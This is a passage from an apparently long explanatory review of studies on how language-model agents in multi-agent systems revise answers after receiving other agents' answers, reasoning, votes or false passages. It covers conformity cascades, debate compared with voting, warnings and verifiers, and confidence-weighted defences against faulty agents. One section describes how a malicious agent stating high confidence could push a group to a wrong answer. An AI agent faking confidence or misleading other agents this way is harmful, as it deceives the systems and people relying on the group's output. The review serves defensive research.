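| No message | 6.9% | 98.3% | 52.6% |
| The sender's answer | 38.8% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
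| The sender's answer and reasoning | 80.2% | 42.2% | 61.2% |
| Answer and reasoning, with instructions to check each claim | 56.9% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

Adding the reasoning made receivers much more likely to switch, whether or not the sender was right. With answers only, they switched in 68 of the 232 pairs, and 45 of those switches (66%) were corrections. With reasoning, they switched in 160 pairs, and 93 of those switches (58%) were corrections. Corrections outnumbered new mistakes by 22 with answers only and by 26 with reasoning, so receivers switched more than twice as often but gained only four more correct answers overall.

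The other three sets of questions showed the same trade-off. Across all four, reasoning raised the correction rate by 12 to 42 percentage points and lowered the preservation rate by 16 to 38. The change in the average ranged from −3.3 to +6.6 points, and all four 95% confidence intervals included zero. But the intervals were wide, and the one for ARC-Challenge ran from −0.5 to 13.3 points, so reasoning may have helped there.

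These receivers already had instructions in their prompt to change an answer only if they found a concrete error in their own reasoning or better-supported evidence, and not merely because a message was present. Even so, 58% of the MedQA receivers that started with the right answer gave it up after reading a wrong solution.

The last row of the table comes from a stricter prompt. After checking the message claim by claim, the receiver had to check its own earlier reasoning the same way and answer from the claims that passed. This mostly made the receiver more reluctant to switch. The average rose by only 0.9 points on MedQA, with an interval from −5.2 to 6.9.

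On GPQA Diamond, the stricter prompt lowered the correction rate from 74.6% to 55.3% and raised the preservation rate from 47.4% to 61.4%. Receivers that had the ordinary prompt and saw only the sender's answer had similar rates, 56.1% and 63.2%, so the stricter prompt roughly cancelled the effect of including the reasoning. If the main goal is to keep the receiver from being misled, showing it only the answer could give a similar result with less computation.

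Even the results for answer-only messages may reflect little more than caution. The researchers compared them with a hypothetical policy that delivers the full message to a random subset of receivers and nothing to the rest. On MedQA, delivering 32% of messages would match the answer-only preservation rate of 80.2% and give a correction rate of 30.6%, compared with 38.8% for answer-only messages. The confidence interval for the difference in correction rates included zero on all four sets.

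The messages had some value. With the larger Qwen3-8B on MedQA, the average was 8.2 points higher with the sender's answer than with no message, and 11.4 points higher with both the answer and the reasoning. The intervals for both gains were above zero. On GPQA Diamond, neither gain was clear.

A small programming test gave a more encouraging result. When receivers saw the sender's full solution, corrections rose from 16 to 21 out of 28, and preservation stayed at 26 out of 28. A correct program may be easier to recognise than a correct diagnosis. But nine of the 28 pairs in each group included an agent whose first attempt had not finished, so some corrections may just have been completed answers.

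### When both agents start wrong

When both agents were wrong, a message almost never helped. Receivers that got a message ended up right in 0.3 to 2.6% of these pairs across the four sets of questions, compared with 1.5 to 2.5% without a message. The messages contained either full reasoning or a model's internal state, transmitted by one of two experimental methods. The researchers did not test answer-only messages on these pairs.

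Such pairs were common because all three agents ran on the same model. The MedQA counts imply that the receiver had also started wrong in 436 of the 552 pairs where the sender was wrong, or 79%. The preservation rate covers only the other 21%. When the sender is wrong, a receiver that runs on the same model will therefore often have no right answer of its own to keep.

The pairs in which only one agent was right come from questions on which the model's answers vary, and repeated sampling would flag many of these. The messages in this experiment were therefore most useful where sampling also works, and they did little to correct the errors that all three agents made.

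### Why it is hard to filter out bad changes

Receivers make both good and bad changes, so one could let them revise freely and then block the bad ones. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that such a filter can only be as good as the available signals are at showing whether the first answer was right.

If each question has only one right answer, a receiver that changes a right answer must end up with a wrong one, so the change is harmful. Changing a wrong answer cannot make things worse. The harmful changes are therefore exactly those that began from a right answer. So among the cases in which the receiver changed its answer, any score has the same AUROC for detecting harmful changes as for detecting right first answers.

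In the late-fee example, a filter must identify 2% as correct to block the harmful switch to 5%. If the payments agent could do that reliably, it would have had no reason to switch.

Hu calls every change from a wrong answer beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing it. In 33% of these switches, both the old and new answers were wrong. Blocking such a switch doesn't reduce accuracy, so Hu's figures overstate how many useful changes a filter would block.

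### How well models know they were right

The proof doesn't establish how good a filter can be in practice, so Hu measured this on models from six families. The receiver first answered a multiple-choice question. It then received a summary of several other agents' votes, which always went against its answer, and answered again. Hu tried to predict whether the first answer was correct using the receiver's stated confidence, the probabilities it assigned to the options and its internal state.

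The best AUROC for each model and set of questions ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, with a mean of about 0.72. Increasing model size beyond 7 billion parameters didn't help much. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 scored 0.89 with 7 billion parameters and 0.81 with 72 billion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it scored 0.68 and 0.67.

Self-consistency was no better at predicting whether an answer was correct. In the most successful test, Hu drew six samples per question from Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, and the spread of the answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71. Three other tests with six samples on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave 0.57 to 0.69. All four scores are below the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, though the models and questions differed.

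Hu tested larger numbers of samples only with Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA. The AUROC was 0.53 with six samples and 0.57 with 24, a difference well within the margin of error. Sampling was barely better than chance there even with six samples, perhaps because models tend to repeat common misconceptions, so the test doesn't rule out a gain from extra samples on other questions.

Hu calls the limit on self-knowledge a "wall", which is a stronger word than the evidence supports. The measured scores are only the best these detectors achieved, as Hu acknowledges, and a better detector could raise them.

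An imperfect filter can also be worth using. To estimate what a given AUROC would achieve, Hu assumes that the scores for harmful and beneficial changes follow two normal distributions with equal spread. At the threshold that treats both kinds of mistake as equally common and equally bad, the share of harmful changes that the filter blocks is:

Share blocked = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the filter blocks a share p of harmful changes, it also wrongly blocks a share 1 − p of beneficial ones. A filter with an AUROC of 0.72 would block 66% of harmful changes and 34% of beneficial ones. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would block 81% and 19%.

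This improves accuracy only when senders are wrong often enough that the filter blocks more harmful changes than corrections. Suppose a receiver makes 100 changes, 60 harmful and 40 corrections. A filter with an AUROC of 0.72 blocks about 40 harmful changes and 14 corrections, a net gain of 26 right answers. If only 20 of the changes are harmful, the same filter blocks about 13 of them and 27 corrections, a net loss of 14.

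Hu also tried to control the changes by adjusting the model's internal state along the direction that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At moderate strengths, harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together. At the strongest setting, the share of right answers that Qwen2.5 3B abandoned fell from 96% to about 33%, while the share of wrong answers it changed fell from 98% to about 68%. That is considerable selectivity for one small model, but Hu doesn't count it as a usable filter because it also suppressed beneficial changes. Llama 3.1 8B showed no comparable effect.

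### Groups that start mostly wrong

When several agents revise in response to each other, a shared mistake can spread. Hu ran groups through three rounds of revision in which each agent saw the others' votes. On TruthfulQA, groups in which most agents started with the right answer reached a right consensus on 71 to 100% of questions, depending on the run, compared with 0 to 32% for groups in which most started with a wrong answer. The results on ARC-Challenge were similar.

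A simple model gives a rough idea of where the tipping point lies. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, and μ the share of the wrong agents that hold the most common wrong answer. If each agent adopts the most popular answer, the right one wins when p is greater than μ(1 − p). Hu also weights the votes by r, the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right agents. The tipping point is then:

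p* = μr / (1 + μr)

If everyone is equally confident, the tipping point p* is 0.5 when all the wrong agents share one answer and 0.25 when they split evenly among three. Hu measured an average μ of 0.61 and r of 0.95, which put p* at about 0.37, close to where the outcomes changed in the experiments. Hu treats the model as illustrative, partly because showing agents each other's confidence made no difference to the results. The role of μ is more informative, because a group needs more right agents to recover when more of the agents' errors coincide.

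Hu tried several remedies without success:

- **More agents.** Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents had no effect on how often it settled on a wrong answer.
- **A mix of models.** Mixed groups had an accuracy of 60 to 66% on TruthfulQA, compared with 71 to 77% for their best member. That doesn't make mixing useless, since a receiver often won't know which model is best.
- **A right minority.** The majority outvoted it 71 to 100% of the time, although each run had only 5 to 21 questions of this kind.

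In a simulation of groups where wrong agents outnumbered right ones by at least four to one, a filter with an AUROC of 0.89 still left 41% of the groups in a confident wrong consensus. Preventing almost all of these failures required an AUROC of about 0.96.

Disagreement among the agents whose votes the receiver saw did help. A unanimous wrong panel caused about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as a mixed one. Combining many votes into one statement, such as "the team agrees on 5%", could therefore lead to more harmful changes if it hides disagreement.

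### What an argument adds to a vote

The main objection to Hu's pessimism is that the receivers saw only votes. A real message might cite a clause on page nine that raises the late fee to 5% after 60 days. The receiver could then check the clause and learn something about its first answer that it couldn't have learned from its confidence. Hu's proof still holds, because blocking a harmful change still requires knowing that the first answer was right. But the 0.64 to 0.89 range no longer applies, since the receiver has new information. Hu accepts this point and recommends adding information before the agent revises, for example by retrieving evidence or using an external verifier.

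Votes alone do seem to give receivers little basis for deciding when to change an answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) gave four small open models the answers of six simulated agents, without reasons. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, compared with 15.6% when the six disagreed. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up from 32.7%.

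The models behind these averages differed widely. Qwen2.5 7B nearly always followed the group, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma 2 9B abandoned only 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%. Averaging correction and preservation, as in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, gives 51% for Qwen and 39 to 43% for the other three models. None did much better than a receiver that copies at random. This is not surprising, because the researchers decided whether the simulated agents were right. A unanimous vote was therefore no evidence of the truth, and the models could rely only on their own knowledge.

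Repeating a wrong answer may sway a model even when the answer isn't attributed to anyone. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, inserted six unattributed lines that stated a wrong answer. Six small models then abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when simply asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%. A duplicated message could therefore have much the same effect as several agents agreeing, so a receiver should remove duplicates before it counts votes.

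*Beyond Final Accuracy* compares messages that include reasoning with bare answers. Reasoning made receivers switch more often, but it didn't clearly improve their ability to tell right senders from wrong ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents running on a Ministral model abandoned correct answers to hard arithmetic problems 70% of the time after reading other agents' reasoning.

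Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-4o, a stronger model, on questions where five agents had disagreed. They adjusted for how many of the other agents backed each agent's first answer. When at least one of the others was right, agents that started wrong switched to a right answer in 33% of cases after seeing only the others' answers, and in 40% after also seeing their reasoning. Agents that started right switched to a wrong answer in 24% and 32% of cases, respectively. Seeing reasoning raised both rates by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed.

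Hao and colleagues also found 487 cases in which an agent ignored the others' answers but switched once it saw their reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected a wrong answer, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 36% replaced one wrong answer with another. On the full set of questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after agents read each other's reasoning. It was right just as often after they only reconsidered their own answers, which used far fewer tokens.

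These experiments tested only half of the objection. The agents had the same question and ran on the same model, so a message could offer a different line of reasoning but not a document the receiver had never seen. The results show that arguments between similar agents help less than one might hope, but they leave open whether a receiver would use new information, such as the clause on page nine.

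Training may also improve how a receiver handles arguments. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that training models only to resist wrong answers left them unable to accept right ones, while training them to do both gave the best overall accuracy. This doesn't contradict Hu's proof, but it suggests that training can change a model's trade-off between correcting wrong answers and preserving right ones.

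### Newer models and questions without fixed answers

Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and GPT-4o is now old. However, Hao and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, on 500 cases in which a single agent proposed a wrong answer.

| What the message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
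| A statement that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that does not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. The newer models did so less often than GPT-4o, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers chose cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead. Compared with a simple assertion, general text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely, which suggests DeepSeek paid more attention to the content of the message. All three models were most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a plausible argument.

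Nearly all of these questions also had a single right answer, usually from a short list of options. Hu obtained similar results on maths problems with free-form answers, where the best AUROC for each of two models ranged from 0.58 to 0.85. But the proof depends on each answer being either right or wrong. An agent revising a long summary of a contract can correct the late fee and get the payment deadline wrong in the same edit, so a filter would have to judge each change separately.

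Reported events, such as the client's phone approval, don't fit this setup because the receiver has no first answer to keep or change. It can only decide whether to believe the sender.

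## Misinformed and malicious senders

In most of the experiments so far, senders that were wrong had made their own mistakes. A sender can also be wrong because it read something false, or because someone set it up to mislead. A misinformed sender passes on its material in good faith, but a malicious one can tailor its message to the receiver's check.

Suppose three agents have to decide what late fee a contract allows. All three have the contract, which says 2%, but one has also retrieved a web page that wrongly says the client agreed to 5%. If that agent argues for 5%, the other two can discuss the fee with it or outvote it.

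### What a false passage does to one agent

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared these two options in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They took 1,142 questions from three datasets: Complex Web Questions (facts that take several steps to find), ETHICS (whether most people would consider an act ethical) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two words completes a sentence). For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote a plain false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, such as rumour, satire and propaganda. This produced 10,278 false passages.

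The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, three open-weight models that are some way behind today's strongest. They gave a single agent a false passage about the question, presented as extra information with no hint that it might be false. This lowered the agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

The length of the prompt does not explain this drop. Filler text, Wikipedia passages on other topics and false passages written for other questions changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception of 19 points. Style also mattered little, since a satirical version lowered accuracy about as much as a sober one.

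But many of the passages were not very misleading. GPT-OSS and GLM judged whether each one contradicted the right answer and supported a wrong one, and the later experiments used only questions whose plain false statement passed. For WinoGrande, whose sentences describe fictional scenes, the statement only had to support the wrong answer. This left 98 questions from Complex Web Questions, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. On ETHICS, the selected statements lowered accuracy by 57 to 81 points, compared with 14 to 27 for the others, so the results for groups come from tests with unusually effective falsehoods.

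### Debate compared with a vote

In the debates, three copies of a model discussed a question for up to five turns, and one, two or all three of them had the false passage. The others saw only what the misinformed agents wrote, not the passage itself. After the third turn, the agents voted on the answer.

A debate like this can look robust even if discussion doesn't help, because two agents that have never seen the falsehood can outvote the third. To measure what the discussion adds, Becker and colleagues drew three independent samples from the same model, gave the passage to as many of them as in the debate, and took the majority answer. The table shows the debate's accuracy minus the vote's, in percentage points.

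| Dataset and model | One misinformed | Two misinformed | Three misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions, Llama | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| Complex Web Questions, GLM | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| Complex Web Questions, GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| ETHICS, Llama | −7 | +21 | +11 |
| ETHICS, GLM | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| ETHICS, GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande, Llama | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| WinoGrande, GLM | −2 | +14 | +5 |
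| WinoGrande, GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and in two of the nine cases it was significantly worse even after correction for multiple tests. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was usually better, the exception being Llama on WinoGrande, and ten of those 18 differences remained significant after the correction.

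An invented example shows why the vote behaves this way. Suppose an agent is right 85% of the time without the false passage and 35% of the time with it, and that the agents' errors are independent. A majority of three is then right 94% of the time if no agent has the passage, 81% if one has it, 51% if two have it and 28% if all three have it. When only one agent is misinformed, the other two usually outvote it. When all three are misinformed, voting is less accurate than relying on one of them alone, which would be right 35% of the time. With 15 misinformed agents, the majority would be right only about 11% of the time.

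Real samples from one model are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect of voting in both directions. In the experiment, a vote of three differed from a single agent by at most 4 points when there was no false passage. But the example shows that a receiver should avoid pasting the sender's message into every prompt, because all ten samples are then exposed to the same falsehood. The receiver can keep the falsehood out of the samples by first answering the question from its own material.

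When all three agents had the passage, debate recovered only part of the lost accuracy. They still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had never seen the passage.

### How the false answer spreads

The misinformed agent opened with the intended wrong answer in 30 to 64% of the debates. As a result, it initially disagreed with a given uninformed agent in 50 to 93% of cases, compared with 7 to 39% for two uninformed agents.

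The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive in these disagreements. Uninformed agents adopted its answer on the next turn in 10 to 32% of cases, compared with 26 to 71% when they disagreed with another uninformed agent. Part of this gap arises because an uninformed agent that disagrees with the misinformed one is usually right. In the terms used for *Beyond Final Accuracy*, the uninformed agents corrected their mistakes more readily than they abandoned right answers on the first exchange, but the difference was no longer clear by the next turn.

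True information also spread better than false information on WinoGrande. Giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48 to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28% of the loss from giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on Complex Web Questions, and there was none for GLM on that dataset.

Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Becker and colleagues also tried a rule they call consensus, which takes the last speaker's answer as the group's answer. On ETHICS, with one misinformed agent, debates under this rule were 15 to 20 points less accurate than the independent vote. When all three agents were misinformed, the rule did about as well as voting or better, with gains of up to 9 points. A system in which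 one agent merges the others' proposals has a similar weakness, because the merging agent also speaks last and may be misinformed.

### A warning and a verifier

Becker and colleagues tested two simple defences. In one, they added a sentence to every agent's prompt saying that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and telling the agent to check it against its own knowledge and the task.

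When all three agents had the false passage, the warning improved accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under the last-speaker rule. When only one agent had it, the warning raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande, and on ETHICS for GPT-OSS. In the other cases, the two agents without the passage already determined the answer.

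A warning could also make agents reject true information. When agents received a true passage or no passage, the warning changed accuracy by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Each test covered only about 100 to 150 questions, so the warning could still lower accuracy by a few points. Even then, it would be worth using for an agent that often receives false material, but perhaps not for one that rarely does.

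The warning works by prompting the agent to check what it already knows. An agent that has the contract can reread it and find the 2% figure. For a reported event such as the phone approval, the warning could only make the agent more suspicious of approvals in general, whether true or false.

The other defence was a separate verifier agent, which worked as follows:

1. The verifier read the whole discussion after the agents had stated their solutions.
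2. It listed every factual claim that the question itself did not support, and noted whether each one seemed plausible or doubtful. Its instructions forbade it to answer the question.
3. The agents received this list, then restated their final answers and voted.

With one misinformed agent, the verifier changed 2 to 25% of final answers but never raised accuracy. On ETHICS, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to the report arriving after the agents had settled on their answers.

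The verifier's instructions may partly explain the poor result. Answering a factual question requires facts that the question doesn't contain, so a list of unsupported claims will include true ones as well as false ones. The verifier also had no source to check the claims against and had to rely on a model's judgment of what is plausible. The uninformed majority had often already countered the single misinformed agent, which left the verifier little to fix. The result is stronger evidence against this particular verifier than against separate checking in general.

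### Debate compared with revising alone

In a debate, an agent sees other agents' messages and also gets another chance to think. *The Cost of Consensus* separates the effects of the two. Teams of ten identical agents answered a question, revised their answers twice, and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent saw the answers and reasoning of the other nine, while in the self-correction condition it saw only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the other agents' messages with reasoning about unrelated problems.

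The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with awkwardly large numbers, and from difficult subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
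| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate never did better than ten agents that revise alone, though it often looks impressive compared with one agent's first attempt. In four of the six rows, debate was significantly worse than the better of the two controls, and for Llama the difference was not significant. Debate also used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens as self-correction.

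One reason is that debate reduced the variety of answers without making the team's final answer more reliable. On the MMLU questions, 90% of the Qwen agents in a typical team agreed after debate, compared with 82% after self-correction. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 74% of these questions, but the team chose it on only 61%.

The Ministral result on GSM-Hard calls for some caution because many answers probably broke off before the end. Agents had a limit of 350 tokens per answer on that test. Judging by the token counts, Ministral agents used about 338 on average in the last round of debate, compared with about 253 when they revised alone. In an early trial on MMLU, the same limit left 82% of Ministral's answers unreadable, and the researchers raised it for that test but not for GSM-Hard. The 70% rate at which Ministral abandoned right answers is therefore probably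 inflated too.

### When each agent rewrites the last one's work

Many systems pass a text from one agent to the next without debate. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 such chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the earlier agents had written, then wrote its own version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B.

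The researchers split each response into individual claims, compared each claim with a list of reference facts, and asked a language model to judge it as well. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, so errors did not build up from agent to agent.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which is surprising if the agents were mainly correcting errors. Changes to individual claims may explain the drop. From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected and 19% became less wrong, but 11% disappeared, and in another 4% an agent distorted or removed something true. Removing claims can reduce the number of false ones, but it may also leave out facts that the reader needs.

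Some of the improvement comes from the order of the models. The average scores show that GPT-5.3 always came first in the main experiment and Llama always third, so the fall from 0.422 to 0.272 mixes the effect of revision with the difference between two models. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 to 0.271, and chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 to 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it wrote first, so it produced fewer unsupported claims when it had earlier drafts to work from. That improvement of about 0.08 to 0.09 is a little over half of the 0.15 drop in the main experiment.

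A receiver also has to ask whether other agents were needed for this. A single model that revised its own draft scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single response without revision. Retrieving outside documents gave better factual accuracy than the chain of agents, which had no access to them.

### How the three designs differ

The three experiments seem to disagree about whether agents improve each other's answers, but they studied different errors and made different comparisons.

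| Study | Source of the error | What an agent receives from others | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | A false passage given to some agents | Messages in a discussion | A vote of independent samples with the same passages |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | The agents' own mistakes | Nine answers with reasoning | Ten agents that revise alone |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Unsupported claims in the first response | All earlier responses | Mainly the first agent's response |

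The comparison with the first response is the weakest of the three, because any improvement that a second attempt alone would have produced is counted as a benefit of hearing from other agents. *The Cost of Consensus* controls for this and finds no benefit from debate. But its agents all had the same information, so they had little to tell each other.

The independent vote in Becker and colleagues' experiment controls for how many agents had the false passage, but not for the chance to reconsider. The agents in the debate could reconsider over several turns, while each sample in the vote answered once. This difference matters most when all three agents had the same passage, because none of them had information that the others lacked. The gain of up to 24 points may have come from an agent that resisted the passage and persuaded the others, or it may have come from the extra turns. If it came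 from the extra turns, a misinformed agent that rechecked its own work would have done as well. A test with self-correcting agents that all had the false passage would distinguish between the two explanations.

For the late-fee decision, the best check depends on how many agents have read the false web page. If only one has, an independent vote is at least as accurate as a discussion and uses fewer tokens. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the vote used 900 to 4,800 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for debates. If most of the agents have read the page, a discussion may help, but a warning in the prompt should come first because it adds almost no tokens. However, the receiver usually lacks information about how many agents have read the page.

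### Weighting messages by confidence

A vote fails when most of the agents are wrong, so some systems give more weight to agents that seem more reliable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to malicious senders. It uses the term Byzantine fault from distributed computing, where it means that a component can behave in any way, including sending different lies to different recipients.

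Their method has three steps:

1. **Measure confidence.** Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1. One version simply asks the agent to state its confidence. The other takes the score from a probe on the model's internal state.
2. **Adopt better-supported answers.** Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it can communicate with. If another agent has a higher score, it takes over that agent's answer.
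3. **Choose the group's answer.** The system averages the scores of the agents that support each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

In one of the paper's examples, six agents wrongly answer 18 to a maths problem with a confidence of 0.005 each, and one correctly answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. A majority vote would choose 18, but the weighted method chooses 6 because 6 has the higher average confidence.

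The main experiments used seven agents, six of them supposedly malicious. The researchers connected them in several ways, including a chain, a star around one central agent, and a complete network in which every agent could reach every other. The tasks were GSM8K maths problems and XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly treats harmless requests as unsafe. The ranges in the table cover all the networks.

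| Source of confidence | Task | Agents right at the start | Agents right at the end | Group answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | GSM8K | 14% | 29–100% | 100% |
| Probe | XSTest | 14% | 29–100% | 100% |
| Stated by the agent | GSM8K | 59–70% | 69–100% | 90–100% |
| Stated by the agent | XSTest | 17–31% | 4–43% | 20–40% |

With the probe, the group chose the right answer every time, even in networks where most agents stayed wrong because the confident agent's answer couldn't reach them. Stated confidence worked well on maths but badly on XSTest, where in some networks fewer agents were right at the end than at the start.

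### What "malicious" meant in the experiment

The malicious agents in these experiments were only weaker models making ordinary mistakes, so the results are less remarkable than they sound. These agents were not trying to mislead anyone or inflate their scores. In the version with stated confidence, the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the other six on GPT-3.5-turbo. In the version with the probe, the honest agent ran on Llama 3.1 8B and the others on Llama 3 8B.

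Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model tended to answer them correctly and the weaker one did not. With the probe, exactly one agent in seven was right at the start, which would happen if the honest agent got all ten questions right and the others got none. Six copies of a model that make the same mistake with the same low score are equivalent to one dissenting agent, so the test came close to just comparing two models' probe scores on ten questions.

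In the maths test with stated confidence, 59 to 70% of the seven agents' initial answers were right, so the six weaker, malicious agents must have been right at least half the time. An ordinary majority vote might have done well there too.

### Why the one-third limit still holds

Zheng and colleagues cite the classical result, from Leslie Lamport's work on the "Byzantine generals" problem, that a system can tolerate faults only in fewer than one third of its components. A group of seven agents can therefore tolerate at most two faulty ones. Zheng and colleagues say their method goes far beyond this limit, since it worked when six of the seven agents were faulty.

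A case with three agents shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a manager agent must send the same instruction to a payments agent and an audit agent. The payments agent receives "pay", but the audit agent reports that it received "don't pay". Either the manager sent two different instructions or the audit agent is lying. The payments agent would see the same messages in both cases, so no rule for interpreting them can be right in both. A fourth agent would supply another report, and the honest agents can always reach agreement if only one of the four is faulty.

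The limit concerns guarantees, so a protocol that satisfies it must work whatever the faulty agents do, even in the worst case. Zheng and colleagues measured how often their method worked against one mild kind of fault on twenty selected questions. They did not test the worst case.

The two problems also have different goals. The classical result concerns agreement among the honest agents, which is trivial when six of the seven agents are faulty, because only one is honest. The experiment measures whether the group finds the right answer to a maths problem. An honest agent can work that out without trusting anyone, because the answer is a re-derivable claim. The manager's instruction is closer to a reported event, since the other agents can learn of it only through messages. The extra tolerance depends on honest agents having a way to find the truth without relying on messages.

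### A malicious sender that appears confident

Averaging confidence in step 3 lets one confident, correct agent overrule six unconfident faulty ones, but it also lets one confident liar overrule six honest agents. Suppose six honest agents read the contract correctly as 2%, each with a confidence of 0.90, and a malicious agent claims 5% with a confidence of 0.99. The group chooses 5% because its average confidence is higher. In a complete network the outcome is worse, because all six honest agents switch to 5% in step 2 and none are left to support the right answer.

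Adding up the scores instead of averaging them would fix this example, since 2% would total 5.4 against 0.99. But it would also bring back the weakness the method was meant to remove, because six wrong agents with a confidence of 0.2 each would total 1.2 and beat one right agent at 0.9. Any rule that lets one right agent overrule six wrong ones needs some way to tell which agents are right, and this method has only the confidence score, so it can be no more secure than that score.

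Stated confidence offers almost no security, because a malicious sender can state any number. It is a poor guide even when agents have no reason to lie. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Qwen agents that had debated the GSM-Hard problems reported an average confidence of 98%, but only 56% of them were right. The agents that were right were only 2.4 points more confident than those that were wrong. This difference ranged from 0.5 to 7.4 points across the six debate conditions.

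A probe is harder to fool, but the receiver has to run it on the sender's model, which is realistic mainly when one organisation operates all the agents. If the sender runs the probe and reports the result, the score is just another claim in the message.

Even a trustworthy probe may not catch a misinformed sender. Zheng and colleagues trained their probe to recognise a model's ordinary mistakes, and the best versions were right about 84 to 95% of the time on new examples. They did not test it on agents that had read a convincing false passage, whose internal state might be much like that of an agent with the right answer.

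The phone approval is even harder to verify, because a sender that claims to be the only witness could send the same message with the same confidence whether it is honest or lying. The receiver would need something like a signed record of the call to tell which.

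## Checkers that do not see the author's answer

Suppose the payments agent reads "the contract allows a late fee of 5%" and then opens the contract to check. Because it has already seen the figure, it may read an ambiguous clause as supporting 5%. It might have arrived at 2% if it had been asked only what late fee the contract allows. This bias towards an answer already given is called anchoring. One remedy is role separation, in which one model call writes a claim and another checks it, each with its own instructions and context. Both calls can go to the same model. In the strictest version, the checker never sees the answer and must work out its own.

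*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a checker that sees the question, the documents and the answer together tends to judge whether the answer is coherent, not whether the documents support it, and so endorses fluent errors. The judges that Advani tested fit this description, because they took confident closing language as a sign of finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) extends the argument to checkers that see the conversation that produced the answer. It compares withholding that conversation to peer review by scientists who did not run the experiment.

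### Chain-of-Verification

An early version of this idea had a single model check its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, used four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model answers the question.
2. **Write check questions.** It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. **Answer them.** In the stricter versions, the prompt contains only the check questions, so the model can't copy from the draft.
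4. **Revise.** The model writes a final answer with the draft and the new answers in view.

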